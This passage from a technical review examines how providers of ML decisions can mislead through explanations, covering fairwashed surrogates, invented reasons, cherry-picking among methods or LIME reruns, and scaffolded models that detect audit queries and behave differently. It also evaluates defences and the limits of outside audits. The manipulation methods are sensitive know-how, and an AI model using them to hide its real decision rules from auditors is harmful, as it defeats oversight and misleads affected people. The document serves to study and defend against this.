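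Aïvodji and colleagues also produced a separate explanation for each of 2,634 women in the census data and 285 black defendants in the ProPublica data who had received unfavourable predictions. With the heaviest penalty on unfairness, they found a completely fair rule list for each woman and one at most half as unfair as the model for each defendant.

These individual results are weaker evidence than they appear. An explanation counted as faithful if it gave the same decision as the model for that one person. A rule that refuses everybody would pass for anyone who was refused and also count as perfectly fair. The search did penalize errors on similar people, but at that setting it weighted fairness nine times as heavily as accuracy. An auditor who also measured local loss would be much more likely to notice a poor explanation.

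The explanations for groups that had complained agreed with the model slightly less often on people outside those groups. This suggested that a fairwashed explanation might fail as more people joined the complaint. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations can also hold for people outside the original group, and that the attack can transfer from one black-box model to another.

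### Inventing a reason

A surrogate for a whole group has to match many decisions, whereas the reason a provider gives to one person has to fit only that person's decision. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a club bouncer who turns someone away because of skin colour but says it is because of their white shoes. The person can check that their shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer has let in other people wearing white shoes.

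A lender could tell a 22-year-old that it declined her application because her income was below $35,000. If she earns $31,000, the statement about her income is true and consistent with the refusal, but she has no way to discover that the lender approved older applicants with the same income.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a provider can always find a rule that uses only permitted features and matches the decision it gave. Every yes-or-no rule on those features has an exact opposite, and for any applicant one of the two gives the decision she received. Half of all such rules therefore agree with that decision, and the provider can base its explanation on any of them. Le Merrer and Trédan also describe a version for decision trees, which removes the questions about sensitive features and keeps the rest of the path that the applicant followed. The result is a valid decision tree, so the explanation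 looks ordinary.

The proof assumes that the person sees a single explanation and can't inspect the model. Someone who saw more cases might find two people who match on every permitted feature but received different decisions. The lender could not then explain both decisions with a rule based only on permitted features.

Such pairs may be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German Credit and chose four features that a provider would want to hide: employment, sex and marital status (one combined feature), age, and foreign status. Replacing all four with another customer's values changed the decision in 4.25% of cases on average, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. These were ordinary networks trained to predict credit risk. A lender whose model relied heavily on a sensitive feature would produce more contradictions and be easier to catch.

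### Choosing among honest explanations

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision, so a provider may not need to falsify anything. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. One described a refused loan for which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

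Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on the model's gradients. For a neural network trained on their seven-feature version of COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on German Credit, which has 20 features. Sampling noise explains little of this disagreement, because they used enough perturbed points that adding more barely changed the results.

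The methods disagreed more on text than on these tables of data. For a model that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top patches, probably partly because they used the same patches as features. The methods based on slopes ranked individual pixels and disagreed strongly, with a rank correlation of only 0.001 between two of them. The models tested were small by current standards, so the results show that disagreement is common, but not how often it affects the models that lenders and hospitals use today.

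In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS defendants and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option. They chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies the model's slope by the feature's value, only 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was. For another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better.

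Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of 14 people (86%) described either using arbitrary rules of thumb or having no way to resolve disagreements between explanations in their everyday work. The sample is small, but this reliance on intuition is still a concern. A lender's analyst who believes the model is fair may honestly prefer the explanation that leaves out race, and the applicant would be no better off than if the analyst had meant to deceive her.

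Goethals and colleagues describe three ways a provider can deliberately exploit this freedom: switching methods, changing the settings of one method, or rerunning a randomized method until it likes the result. In each case the explanation remains technically correct. They illustrate the first with a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. They ran ten algorithms that search for changes that would have led to approval, and nine found an answer. One algorithm changed only the applicant's bank account, and another changed only the entry for other investments. A third changed all 14 features, including sex. A lender could therefore include any feature in the explanation by switching algorithms.

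Choosing LIME's settings is a similar way to manipulate an explanation. In the revised loan example, a lender that wanted to keep income out of the explanation could choose the kernel width at which income disappears, and still report an R² of 0.80. It could also choose among the 48 variants of LIME in the survey by Knab and colleagues, and cite a published paper to support its choice.

Rerunning LIME is less powerful, but it can remove a feature near the bottom of the list. Suppose the explanation shows ten features, and a sensitive feature is tenth, with a coefficient 0.01 above the eleventh feature's. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent and each has the standard error of 0.0065 calculated earlier, the order reverses in about 14% of runs. A lender that runs LIME 20 times then has a 95% chance of getting at least one list without the sensitive feature. If the gap were 0.2,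 rerunning LIME would almost never work.

This kind of manipulation leaves very little evidence. An auditor who repeats the analysis with the same method, settings and random seed will get the same explanation. The evidence would be in the lender's discarded results, which the auditor doesn't see. The lender may also have a reasonable defence of its choice, because no method is correct for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each method starts from different assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions, which would help an auditor see what the lender chose but not how many alternatives it tried first.

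Requiring several methods to agree would make selective reporting harder, but it would not fully solve the problem either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can control when training a model. A lender could train its model this way to make its explanations more consistent. Their agreement would then be partly a product of the training, and so weaker evidence that the explanations were right.

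Goethals and colleagues note that loan applicants may also benefit from seeing more than one explanation. The danger comes from letting the provider see all of them and show the applicant only the one it prefers.

### Evidence of deliberate manipulation

The evidence for these kinds of manipulation comes from experiments and proofs, not from companies caught doing it. The closest real example is a button Facebook introduced to tell users why they were seeing an advertisement. According to Le Merrer and Trédan, Andreou and colleagues found that these explanations were "incomplete and can be misleading" and suggested that a malicious company could use them to hide its true reasons, but did not show that Facebook had done so. They also found that advertisers' targeting could draw on as many as 893 features, so even an honest explanation would have to leave most of them out.

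The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that manipulation is rare, especially for selective reporting, where every published explanation is genuine. The table lists what an investigator would need to detect each kind of manipulation, and includes scaffolded models for comparison.

| What the manipulator controls | Does the model change? | Evidence that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model, through scaffolding | Yes | The model's real decisions, compared across groups |
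| The comparison data | No | A new sample that the auditor draws from the full records |
| The wording of the case | No | Explanations of several versions with the same meaning |
| The surrogate | No | The surrogate's agreement with the model, measured separately for each group |
| The stated reason | No | People who match on every permitted feature but received different decisions |
| The choice of method, settings or run | No | A log of every explanation the provider generated, or a procedure fixed in advance |

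## Whether better sampling or detection stops the manipulation

One defence against scaffolded models is to generate perturbed points that look like real applicants. Others test whether the model treats real and perturbed records differently, or avoid perturbed points altogether. None of them would do much to stop a lender from picking a convenient surrogate or showing applicants only the explanation it prefers.

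### Generating realistic records

The simplest way for an explanation method to get realistic points is to use the records of real people who resemble the applicant instead of altered copies of the applicant's record. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja object that real datasets rarely contain enough people close to any one case, so they and others train a second model to generate new records that resemble the real ones.

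Saito and colleagues use CTGAN, which has two competing neural networks. The generator produces synthetic records, and the discriminator classifies records as real or synthetic, as the lender's detector does. To explain a case, the researchers steer the generator towards the case's categories and discard the records that the discriminator scores as least realistic. LIME then fits its surrogate to the rest.

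They tested this on the scaffolded models from the original attack, whose detectors had been trained to recognise LIME's ordinary points. With the generated records, race ranked first in nearly every explanation on COMPAS, and gender ranked first in 61% on German Credit, up from zero with ordinary LIME. On Communities and Crime, the white share of the population ranked first in only 7% of explanations, but it was among the top ten of 100 features in 84%, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME. Most of that increase came from the filter, since the figure was 31% without it.

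Small differences in these results mean little. On German Credit, the unfiltered version put gender first in 61.2% of explanations but in the top three in only 59.2%. That is impossible for a single set of explanations, so the two figures presumably come from separate runs. The generated records did not make the explanations noticeably worse in other respects. Saito and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same prediction to cases that shared the features an explanation highlighted, and their method was within about three percentage points of LIME on all three datasets.

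Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three other generators. The first is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and rebuilds it slightly differently each time. The second draws records from overlapping bell curves fitted to the data. The third follows random paths through decision trees, setting feature values along the way. For KernelSHAP, they generate replacement values near the case being explained, so a record that keeps its value for a large house will usually also get a high price. They report that both LIME and SHAP became much more robust. They later published the approach as *Preventing Deception with Explanation Methods Using Focused Sampling* (2022).

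### Methods tested only for fidelity

Many other variants of LIME change how it samples. Knab and colleagues describe one that concentrates on points near the model's decision boundary and another that uses a language model's attention weights to choose which words to alter. These variants usually aim to give an honest user a more reliable explanation. Such a method might also resist scaffolding, but good fidelity results don't show that it does.

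Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, replace LIME's broken sentences with fluent ones. They choose which words to keep, then ask a large language model to fill the gaps. Half of the new sentences should keep the original label, and the other half should push the classifier towards a different one. Each pattern of kept words produces one sentence, and the kept words stay unchanged. This is meant to avoid the problem that free paraphrasing can change vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so nobody can tell which change moved the prediction. The method needs only 20 sentences for each explanation.

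Explanations of 150 texts were compared with the words that human annotators had marked as important, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is what random ranking would achieve. The method scored 0.68 on film reviews and 0.60 on ungrammatical sentences. These scores were 34% and 135% higher than LIME's, which puts LIME at about 0.51 and 0.25.

In the second comparison, the score of 0.25 means that LIME tended to rank the marked words near the bottom, so reversing its rankings would have given a score of about 0.75. That looks more like a problem with the signs of the coefficients than noise from broken sentences.

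Agreement with people is also a questionable goal for an audit. The newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", which no annotator would have marked. Mihaila and colleagues deliberately mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, which could steer the explanation towards reasons that people expect. They did not test the method on a scaffolded model. Fluent sentences would probably be harder for a detector to spot than "I movie", though text from a language model may have recognisable patterns of its own.

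ABLE, by Khadka and colleagues, was also tested only for fidelity and stability. Its "adversarial" points come from tiny changes that flip the model's decision, not from a dishonest lender. The method starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the case. It pushes each copy just far enough to flip the decision, then pushes the result back until the decision flips again, which gives a pair of points on either side of the decision boundary.

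Across 18 neural networks, the best version averaged an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LIME. Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Three of the four versions also need the model's gradients, which an outside auditor usually can't get. The fourth needs only queries and averaged 0.83.

On a scaffolded model, ABLE might produce an explanation that describes neither the biased rule nor the harmless one. Suppose the model uses its biased rule to refuse a northern applicant with a clean payment record. A small change that makes her record look artificial would switch the model to the harmless rule, which approves her. ABLE could then bracket the boundary where the detector switches rules instead of the boundary of either rule.

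### Looking for signs of two rules

Carmichael and Scheirer use the unrealistic points as evidence of manipulation. Their auditor has a set of real records and the model's decisions on them. For each perturbed point, it finds the most similar real records and measures how unusual the model's output is compared with its decisions on those records.

For example, the scaffolded model will approve an artificial northerner with a clean payment record, although it refuses every real applicant from the north, including those who resemble her. If perturbed points are generally much more surprising than fresh real records, the model probably has two rules. The auditor can also discard the most surprising points and fit the explanation to the rest. Carmichael and Scheirer report that this approach detected scaffolded models and reduced the attack's effect on both LIME and SHAP.

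A model that hasn't been manipulated can also behave unpredictably on records unlike its training data, so some surprising outputs are not signs of manipulation. The comparison works only if the auditor's definition of similarity suits the data and the auditor has a truthful list of real decisions. An auditor who has that list and knows each person's group could also do an outcome audit.

SHLIME, by Chauhan and colleagues, instead multiplies each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP value, which is meant to let one method compensate for the other's weaknesses. On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell gradually.

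A made-up example shows why multiplying helps only up to a point.

| How well the detector fools LIME | Feature | LIME | SHAP | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately | Race | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Moderately | Decoy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Almost completely | Race | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Almost completely | Decoy | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the first case, SHAP's larger value for race corrects the explanation. In the second, LIME's coefficient for race is so close to zero that SHAP's value can't make up for it. The second case is more realistic because detectors easily recognise LIME's points.

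Multiplication also loses the direction of an effect, because two negative values give a positive product. SHAP values can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues describe them as lying between 0 and 1. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet compared SHLIME's ordinary performance with LIME's and SHAP's across a range of datasets.

### Explaining recorded decisions

An explanation method that never queries the model on artificial records gives a scaffolded model nothing to detect. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, take this approach. Their method uses the model's decisions about real cases and asks how much each feature helps to predict them. It fits one formula to the whole dataset:

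$$C(x) \approx F\Big(G + \sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j)\Big)$$

$C(x)$ is the model's output, and $G$ sets the best guess when nothing is known about the person. The function $f_j(x_j)$ is how much learning the value of feature $j$ should change that guess, and the method reports it as the feature's importance. $F$ leaves the sum unchanged when the output is a numerical score and turns it into a probability when the output is a yes-or-no decision. During fitting, the method hides features at random, so the formula has to give a sensible guess from any subset $J$ of them.

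Rawal and colleagues reran the original attack in ten experiments, five with models built to fool LIME and five with models built to fool SHAP. LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 4% of cases in nine of the experiments, and in 35% of cases in the remaining one. Rule of Thumb ranked it first in every case on COMPAS and German Credit, and in about 90% of cases on Communities and Crime.

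The size of the improvement depends partly on the SHAP baseline. In these experiments, SHAP ranked race first for only 1.9% of COMPAS defendants with one decoy, whereas Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found 43% in their replication. But Rule of Thumb would do better than SHAP with either figure.

Rule of Thumb succeeds for much the same reason as an outcome audit, since both examine how the model treats real people. It also has a similar weakness, because a feature's importance depends only on that feature's own value, so every northern applicant gets the same figure for postcode. Under the earlier rule that added 0.3 to the risk of northerners under 25, the squared-error version of the formula would put the effect of living in the north at 0.03 for both a 22-year-old and a 45-year-old. LIME's default settings produced almost the same misleading average.

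### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Realistic sampling and Rule of Thumb can both credit a feature the model never uses if it correlates with one the model does use.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants live in the north of the city, and 80% of these northern applicants have low incomes, compared with 20% of applicants elsewhere. The lender's model uses only income. It predicts a default risk of 0.7 for people with low incomes and 0.2 for everyone else, so the average risk is 0.45. A northern applicant with a low income is therefore 0.25 above the average, and Shapley values divide that difference between her income and her postcode.

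If the method fills in hidden features independently, learning her postcode doesn't change her expected risk. Income gets the whole 0.25. If the method fills them in with values that fit the rest of her record, learning that she lives in the north makes a low income more likely and raises her expected risk to

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$$

Postcode therefore adds 0.15 if it comes before income and nothing if it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.075, and income gets the remaining 0.175. The table also includes a second lender, whose model uses only postcode and gives a risk of 0.7 in the north and 0.2 elsewhere.

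| What the model uses | How the method fills in hidden features | Credit to income | Credit to postcode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income only | Independently | 0.25 | 0 |
| Income only | To fit the rest of the record | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Postcode only | Independently | 0 | 0.25 |
| Postcode only | To fit the rest of the record | 0.075 | 0.175 |

With realistic values, the innocent lender appears to use postcode, and the other lender appears to use it less than it does. In real data, dozens of related columns might split the importance score, which would make the two lenders even harder to tell apart.

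Rule of Thumb gives a similar result. If it hides each feature half the time and minimises squared error, it gives this applicant's postcode an importance of 0.08 under the model that uses only income. This happens because postcode helps predict the model's output when income is hidden.

LIME with realistic points would still get this particular example right, because a formula with a coefficient of zero for postcode fits the income-only model exactly. A feature the model doesn't use can get credit when the surrogate can't match the model exactly. For instance, a model might use income in dollars while LIME's surrogate uses only income ranges. If northern applicants tend to earn less than others in the same range, a postcode coefficient will improve the fit. Drawing the columns independently, as LIME does by default, prevents this.

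The same effect may explain the results on Communities and Crime, where many columns are closely related to the white share of the population. Explanations built from realistic points would then spread importance across these related columns, which fits the finding that the white share was usually in the top ten but rarely first.

Researchers disagree about which answer is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, defend independent replacement. They argue that an explanation of a model should describe what happens to its output when someone changes an input. Incomes may be lower in the north, but an analyst can still change the postcode in a record and leave the income alone. If the output stays the same, the postcode deserves no credit. They consider attempts to "improve" SHAP with realistic values a mistake.

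Frye and colleagues take the opposite view, because replacing values independently can fail to flag a model that infers a person's sex from other columns. Rawal and colleagues also distrust a model's output on combinations of values that never occur in its training data.

Rule of Thumb and SHAP can disagree about whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction. Rawal and colleagues used both to explain a diabetes prediction for a 30-year-old. Her age lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb but raised it according to SHAP.

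They also transformed the diabetes data to remove any correlation between age and the disease. Rule of Thumb then gave age almost no importance, while LIME and SHAP still gave it some. Rawal and colleagues count this as an error by LIME and SHAP, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn about diabetes. But the transformation probably has to use the age column to cancel its influence. If so, changing the age would still change the output.

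The disagreement is largely about which question an explanation should answer. Independent replacement is better for testing whether an honest model uses the postcode column, while realistic values are better for testing whether its decisions are linked to where people live. An auditor will often want to know both, but answering the first question requires querying the model on unusual records, which a scaffolded model can recognise.

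*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that changes features independently but counts only the resulting records that look realistic. Rawal and colleagues object that deciding which records are realistic can be harder than building the classifier.

### When the manipulator knows the defence

Success against an older detector is weak evidence that a defence will work once lenders know about it, because a lender could train a new detector on the improved points. The table shows which defences researchers have tested on scaffolded models, and whether the manipulator could adapt.

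| Defence | Tested on scaffolded models? | Could the manipulator adapt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTGAN records (Saito and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in a second test |
| Three other generators (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja) | Yes | Yes |
| LIME-LLM (Mihaila and colleagues) | No | Not tested |
| ABLE (Khadka and colleagues) | No | Not tested |
| Surprising outputs (Carmichael and Scheirer) | Yes | They assume the owner doesn't know the explanation method |
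| SHLIME (Chauhan and colleagues) | Yes, on COMPAS | No |
| Rule of Thumb (Rawal and colleagues) | Yes | No |

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja gave the manipulator the same generators that their explanation methods used and still found a large improvement over ordinary LIME and SHAP. Saito and colleagues tested their method both ways. The next table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first when they used the filter.

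| Dataset | Manipulator unaware of the generator | Manipulator has the generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German Credit | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The defence still did better than ordinary LIME on all three datasets, but on German Credit it lost more than half of its benefit. Gender was among the top five features in 65.0% of explanations, compared with 64.8% for ordinary LIME, so the defence had no real advantage for an auditor who read that far down the list.

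On Communities and Crime, the white share of the population was among the top ten features in 83% of explanations with the filter and 11% without it. Saito and colleagues gave the manipulator full access to the generator, but they don't say whether the detector's training points had passed through the filter. If those points were unfiltered, the test may overstate how well the filter would work against a manipulator who trained the detector on filtered ones.

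A good enough generator would limit any detector, however much the manipulator knew. Let $s$ be the share of real applicants to whom the model applies its biased rule, and $r$ the share of perturbed points to which it applies the same rule. Then

$$r \ge s - D$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between real and perturbed records. This is the largest difference between the share of real records and the share of perturbed records that any test could flag. If $D$ is 0.2 and the lender applies the biased rule to 90% of real applicants, it must also apply it to at least 70% of the perturbed points. A linear surrogate would then give the sensitive feature a coefficient of roughly 0.7, provided the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the features. To hide the bias, the lender would have to give up much of it.

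LIME's ordinary points offer almost no such protection. A detector with 99% accuracy on an equal mix of real and perturbed records implies that $D$ is at least 0.98. The detectors for KernelSHAP were 71% to 85% accurate, depending on the dataset, so the lower bound on $D$ ranged from 0.42 to 0.70.

An auditor can also train detectors, and if one succeeds, the sampling is unsafe. A failed attempt doesn't prove the sampling safe, because the lender might build a better detector. Even a test against a well-informed manipulator therefore can't guarantee protection against all manipulators.

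Scaffolding would not help a lender who knew that the auditor was using Rule of Thumb, but the lender could tamper with the list of decisions or use a rule whose effects cancel out. For example, a model could treat young northerners much worse and older northerners slightly better, leaving the average for the north unchanged. If age and postcode were unrelated, Rule of Thumb would then give postcode an importance near zero. Comparing decisions by age and area together would still reveal the rule.

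A lender could also detect an audit from the pattern of queries, even if each record is realistic. The detectors in these experiments judge one record at a time, but a lender that runs its own model can see all the records it receives. Five thousand variations on one applicant within a few minutes would look suspicious. An auditor could spread the queries over several weeks and mix them with ordinary applications, but then even a single explanation would take that long to produce.

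## Whether an outsider can check an explanation

How much an outsider can verify depends largely on whether they can query the model. An auditor with this access to a lender's model can run LIME without the lender's help, but most people who receive explanations can't. A refused applicant has only the lender's letter, and a consumer group has only the letters its members send in.

| What the auditor has | Who might be in this position | What the auditor can test |
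| --- | --- | --- |
| One decision and its explanation | A refused applicant | Whether the stated facts about her are true |
| Many decisions with explanations, but no choice of cases | A consumer group | Whether each explanation holds for the other people it covers |
| Answers to any query | A regulator connected to the lender's system | What the model does when a record changes |
| The full model | An inspector with legal powers | How the model reaches its decisions, if it is simple enough to follow |

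One decision is too little, because a provider can always find an innocent rule that fits it, as Le Merrer and Trédan proved.

### Comparing explanations with other people's decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse an auditor who receives many randomly sampled cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation in the form of a region and a rule. To test an explanation, the auditor finds other people in the sample who fall in its region and counts how often the rule gets the model's decisions about them wrong. The goal is to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss, the rule's error rate within the region, is above a chosen threshold. LIME's bar chart doesn't state a region, so a lender that used LIME would have to add one before anybody could test its explanations this way.

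An auditor who checks only one other person per region can't tell how many explanations fail. Suppose an explanation fails when its rule is wrong for more than 15% of the people in its region. One lender's rules are wrong for 10% of the people in every region, so none of its explanations fail. A second lender's rules are perfect in half of the regions and wrong for 20% of people in the rest, so half of its explanations fail. With one other person per region, the auditor finds that the rule is wrong about 10% of the time for both lenders. With two, the results begin to differ, because both people contradict the rule in 1% of the first lender's regions and 2% of the second's.

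Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models that are much harder to tell apart. At a tolerance of 0.01, even 23 people in a region reveal nothing about which of two kinds of model the lender has, although about 50% of explanations fail for one kind and 54% for the other. Using this construction, they prove that any auditing method can fail if the number of cases is no larger than

$$n = \frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{1-8\epsilon}}$$

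Here $\lambda$ is the smallest local mass of any explanation, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance for errors in the estimate. Every method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$ at least a third of the time. When $\epsilon$ is small, the number of cases grows roughly as $1/\lambda$.

The table applies this formula at a tolerance of 0.01. The local masses come from the three-spheres theorem, in which a reasonably accurate linear rule covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the cases when there are $d$ features. The third column is a simpler calculation of the number of cases needed for one region to contain 100 on average.

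| Features | Local mass | Cases for an average of 100 in the region | Minimum from the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 million | 3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 116 billion | 84,000 |
| 41 | 1 in $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ |

With 41 features, the local mass $\lambda$ is $3^{-40}$, so $1/\lambda^{0.92}$ is $3^{36.8}$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{17}$. Dividing by 2,592 gives 140 trillion cases, about 17,000 decisions for every person alive. This is the conservative figure, because the theorem's main statement also divides by the tolerance, which would make it 100 times larger. With ten features, the proven minimum is too small to matter, although the simpler calculation suggests that an auditor would still need millions of cases.

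Combining the two theorems is only an illustration, because they concern different kinds of explanation. The three-spheres theorem is about linear rules inside balls, while the auditing bound is about boxes in which the rule always gives the same decision, as in Anchors.

The bound is also for a demanding task, in which the auditor has to tell a failure rate of 50% from one of 54%. An auditor who only wanted to expose a completely made-up explanation could stop at the first clear contradiction, but finding one still requires one person in the sample to fall inside another person's region. If every region has a local mass of $3^{-40}$, the auditor would need about 3.5 billion cases to expect this to happen once.

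Larger regions make the check feasible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a procedure that splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from one part against the decisions in the other. The number of cases it needs to guarantee success also grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. Suppose every region contains at least a quarter of applicants. The auditor wants to separate rules wrong for under 5% of people from rules wrong for over 15%, and to estimate the share of bad ones to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. With the constants in the proof, this requires about 300,000 decisions. In practice, a rough version of the check might need fewer than a thousand. For example, the auditor could test 400 explanations against 400 further decisions, about 100 of which would fall in each region.

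The lower bound is a worst case, so a particular lender's explanations may be much easier to check. It also requires at least one feature that varies continuously. It doesn't cover a dataset with only a few yes-or-no columns, because no region in such a dataset can be smaller than the rarest combination of answers. The bound doesn't cover SHAP either.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. This is a fair conclusion about guarantees that have to hold for every possible model, but such a group may still catch a bad explanation.

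They also stress that passing the check is not enough to establish trust. For the lender with the postcode rule, the explanation "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" would pass easily, even if it claimed to cover every applicant.

### Catching an invented reason

Pooling decisions works best against a lender that gives a broad false reason, such as the lender that blamed a 22-year-old's refusal on an income below $35,000. Suppose its model is the one with the postcode rule, which refuses 21.6% of all applicants and ignores income. If income is also unrelated to age, postcode and payment record, the model approves about 78% of people who earn less than $35,000. If three of these people are picked at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one was approved, which would contradict the stated reason.

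A careful lender would give a narrower reason, such as an income below $35,000 combined with less than two years at the current address and a loan for a used car. If only one applicant in 10,000 meets all these conditions, a consumer group would have to examine about 10,000 decisions, on average, to find one. A small local mass therefore makes it hard to verify honest reasons or expose invented ones. A regulator could require lenders to state how many past applicants each reason covers, and treat a very small number as a warning.

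To expose a lie, the group also has to apply the lender's stated reason to everyone it covers, including people who were told something else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an earlier check by Dasgupta and colleagues, which tests whether people who receive identical explanations also receive identical decisions. A lender could pass that check by giving its invented reason only to people it refuses and giving approved applicants with low incomes another explanation, such as their good payment records.

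### Choosing the questions

An auditor who can choose the queries can test a model without waiting for the right applicants to appear. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how such an auditor can find out whether changing only one feature ever changes the model's decision.

In the simplest method, which needs no explanations, the auditor makes random pairs of records that differ only in the chosen feature and looks for a pair that receives different decisions. Under the postcode rule, moving an applicant into or out of the north changes the decision only for those under 25 with fewer than two missed payments, who make up 8% of applicants. If the records resemble real applicants, an auditor who tests 36 pairs has a 95% chance of exposing the rule.

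Truthful explanations can reduce the number of queries needed, but how much depends on the type of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest record that would receive the opposite decision. For a linear model, one such explanation is enough to check whether the model uses postcode. The shortest path to the decision boundary changes every feature the model uses, so if postcode is the same in both records, its weight is zero.

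Anchors don't help in the worst case, because an anchor can be truthful yet cover only records whose decisions the auditor could already infer. Typical anchors helped considerably in experiments on linear models. On census data, they let the auditor estimate the model's weights more accurately with fewer than half as many queries.

For decision trees, the explanation was the path of questions that led to the decision. On a census tree with 1,158 nodes, the auditor needed an average of ten queries to discover that the tree used gender, compared with 160 for random testing. On a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, the averages were 54 queries for the auditor and 905 for random testing.

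These savings depend on the lender answering truthfully and the auditor knowing what kind of model the lender uses. They also don't apply to LIME, which *XAudit* doesn't analyse. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that if the lender answers every query from a model other than its real one, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. They suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party, which would answer the queries instead.

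An auditor who already knows some of the model's real decisions can catch false answers about them, so the lender might report decisions truthfully but lie in its explanations. Checking the stated precision of a single anchor to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 records by the formula in *XAudit*, while about 300 random pairs give a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes the decision in 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

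With unrestricted queries, the auditor could also rerun LIME and compare the result with the lender's version. If the two differed by more than sampling noise, the lender probably didn't follow the procedure it described, but a match wouldn't rule out a scaffolded model.

### Comparing a surrogate's errors across groups

A lender accused of bias might explain its whole model with one simple surrogate. The people who complained already know what the lender decided in their cases, so the lender can't change those decisions to fit the surrogate. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses those decisions to detect fairwashing.

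For each group, the auditor measures how often the surrogate approves people the model approved, and how often it approves people the model refused. A surrogate built honestly should make similar errors in both groups. A fairwashed surrogate has to err more in favour of the group that the model treats badly, or more against the other group, to make the two groups' approval rates look similar.

The rule based only on missed payments would fail this comparison. It approves 29% of the northern applicants the postcode model refused, all of them young people with good payment records, but none of those the model refused elsewhere. An auditor who checked ten refused applicants from the north would have a 97% chance of finding at least one whom the rule would approve.

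Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because even a surrogate built honestly tends to understate the model's bias. Suppose that in both groups a surrogate approves 90% of the people the model approved and 10% of the people it refused. If the model's approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, the surrogate's differ by 16. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect surrogate understates the bias even when its error rates are equal across groups.

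The auditor therefore needs a threshold above which a difference between the groups' error rates counts as suspicious. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues measure the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when the rates are equal. They also tested the detector against a dishonest company that knew about it and tried to stay below its threshold. One model trained on COMPAS had a gap of 0.214 between two groups' rates of positive predictions. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present an accurate surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 0.107.

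Even the stricter threshold let the company hide half of the bias. Lowering it further would let the company hide less, but would probably also flag more honest surrogates. The detector's robustness therefore depends on how well the auditor can choose the threshold for a particular dataset and model.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how fair or unfair a surrogate could look while still agreeing closely with the model. If that range is wide and includes surrogates that look completely fair, the lender's chosen surrogate is weak evidence that its model is fair.

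An auditor who has the data for the error comparison could also do an outcome audit, but the comparison adds evidence that the explanation itself is misleading. The comparison tests one surrogate for everybody, so an auditor would have to adapt it for LIME, which fits a separate surrogate for each prediction.

### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

Lenders often want to keep their models secret, and secrecy makes it easier to use one model for decisions and another for explanations. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prevent this. They object to checks that pool many people's decisions and explanations, because customers would have to collect these from other people and would bear the burden of proof.

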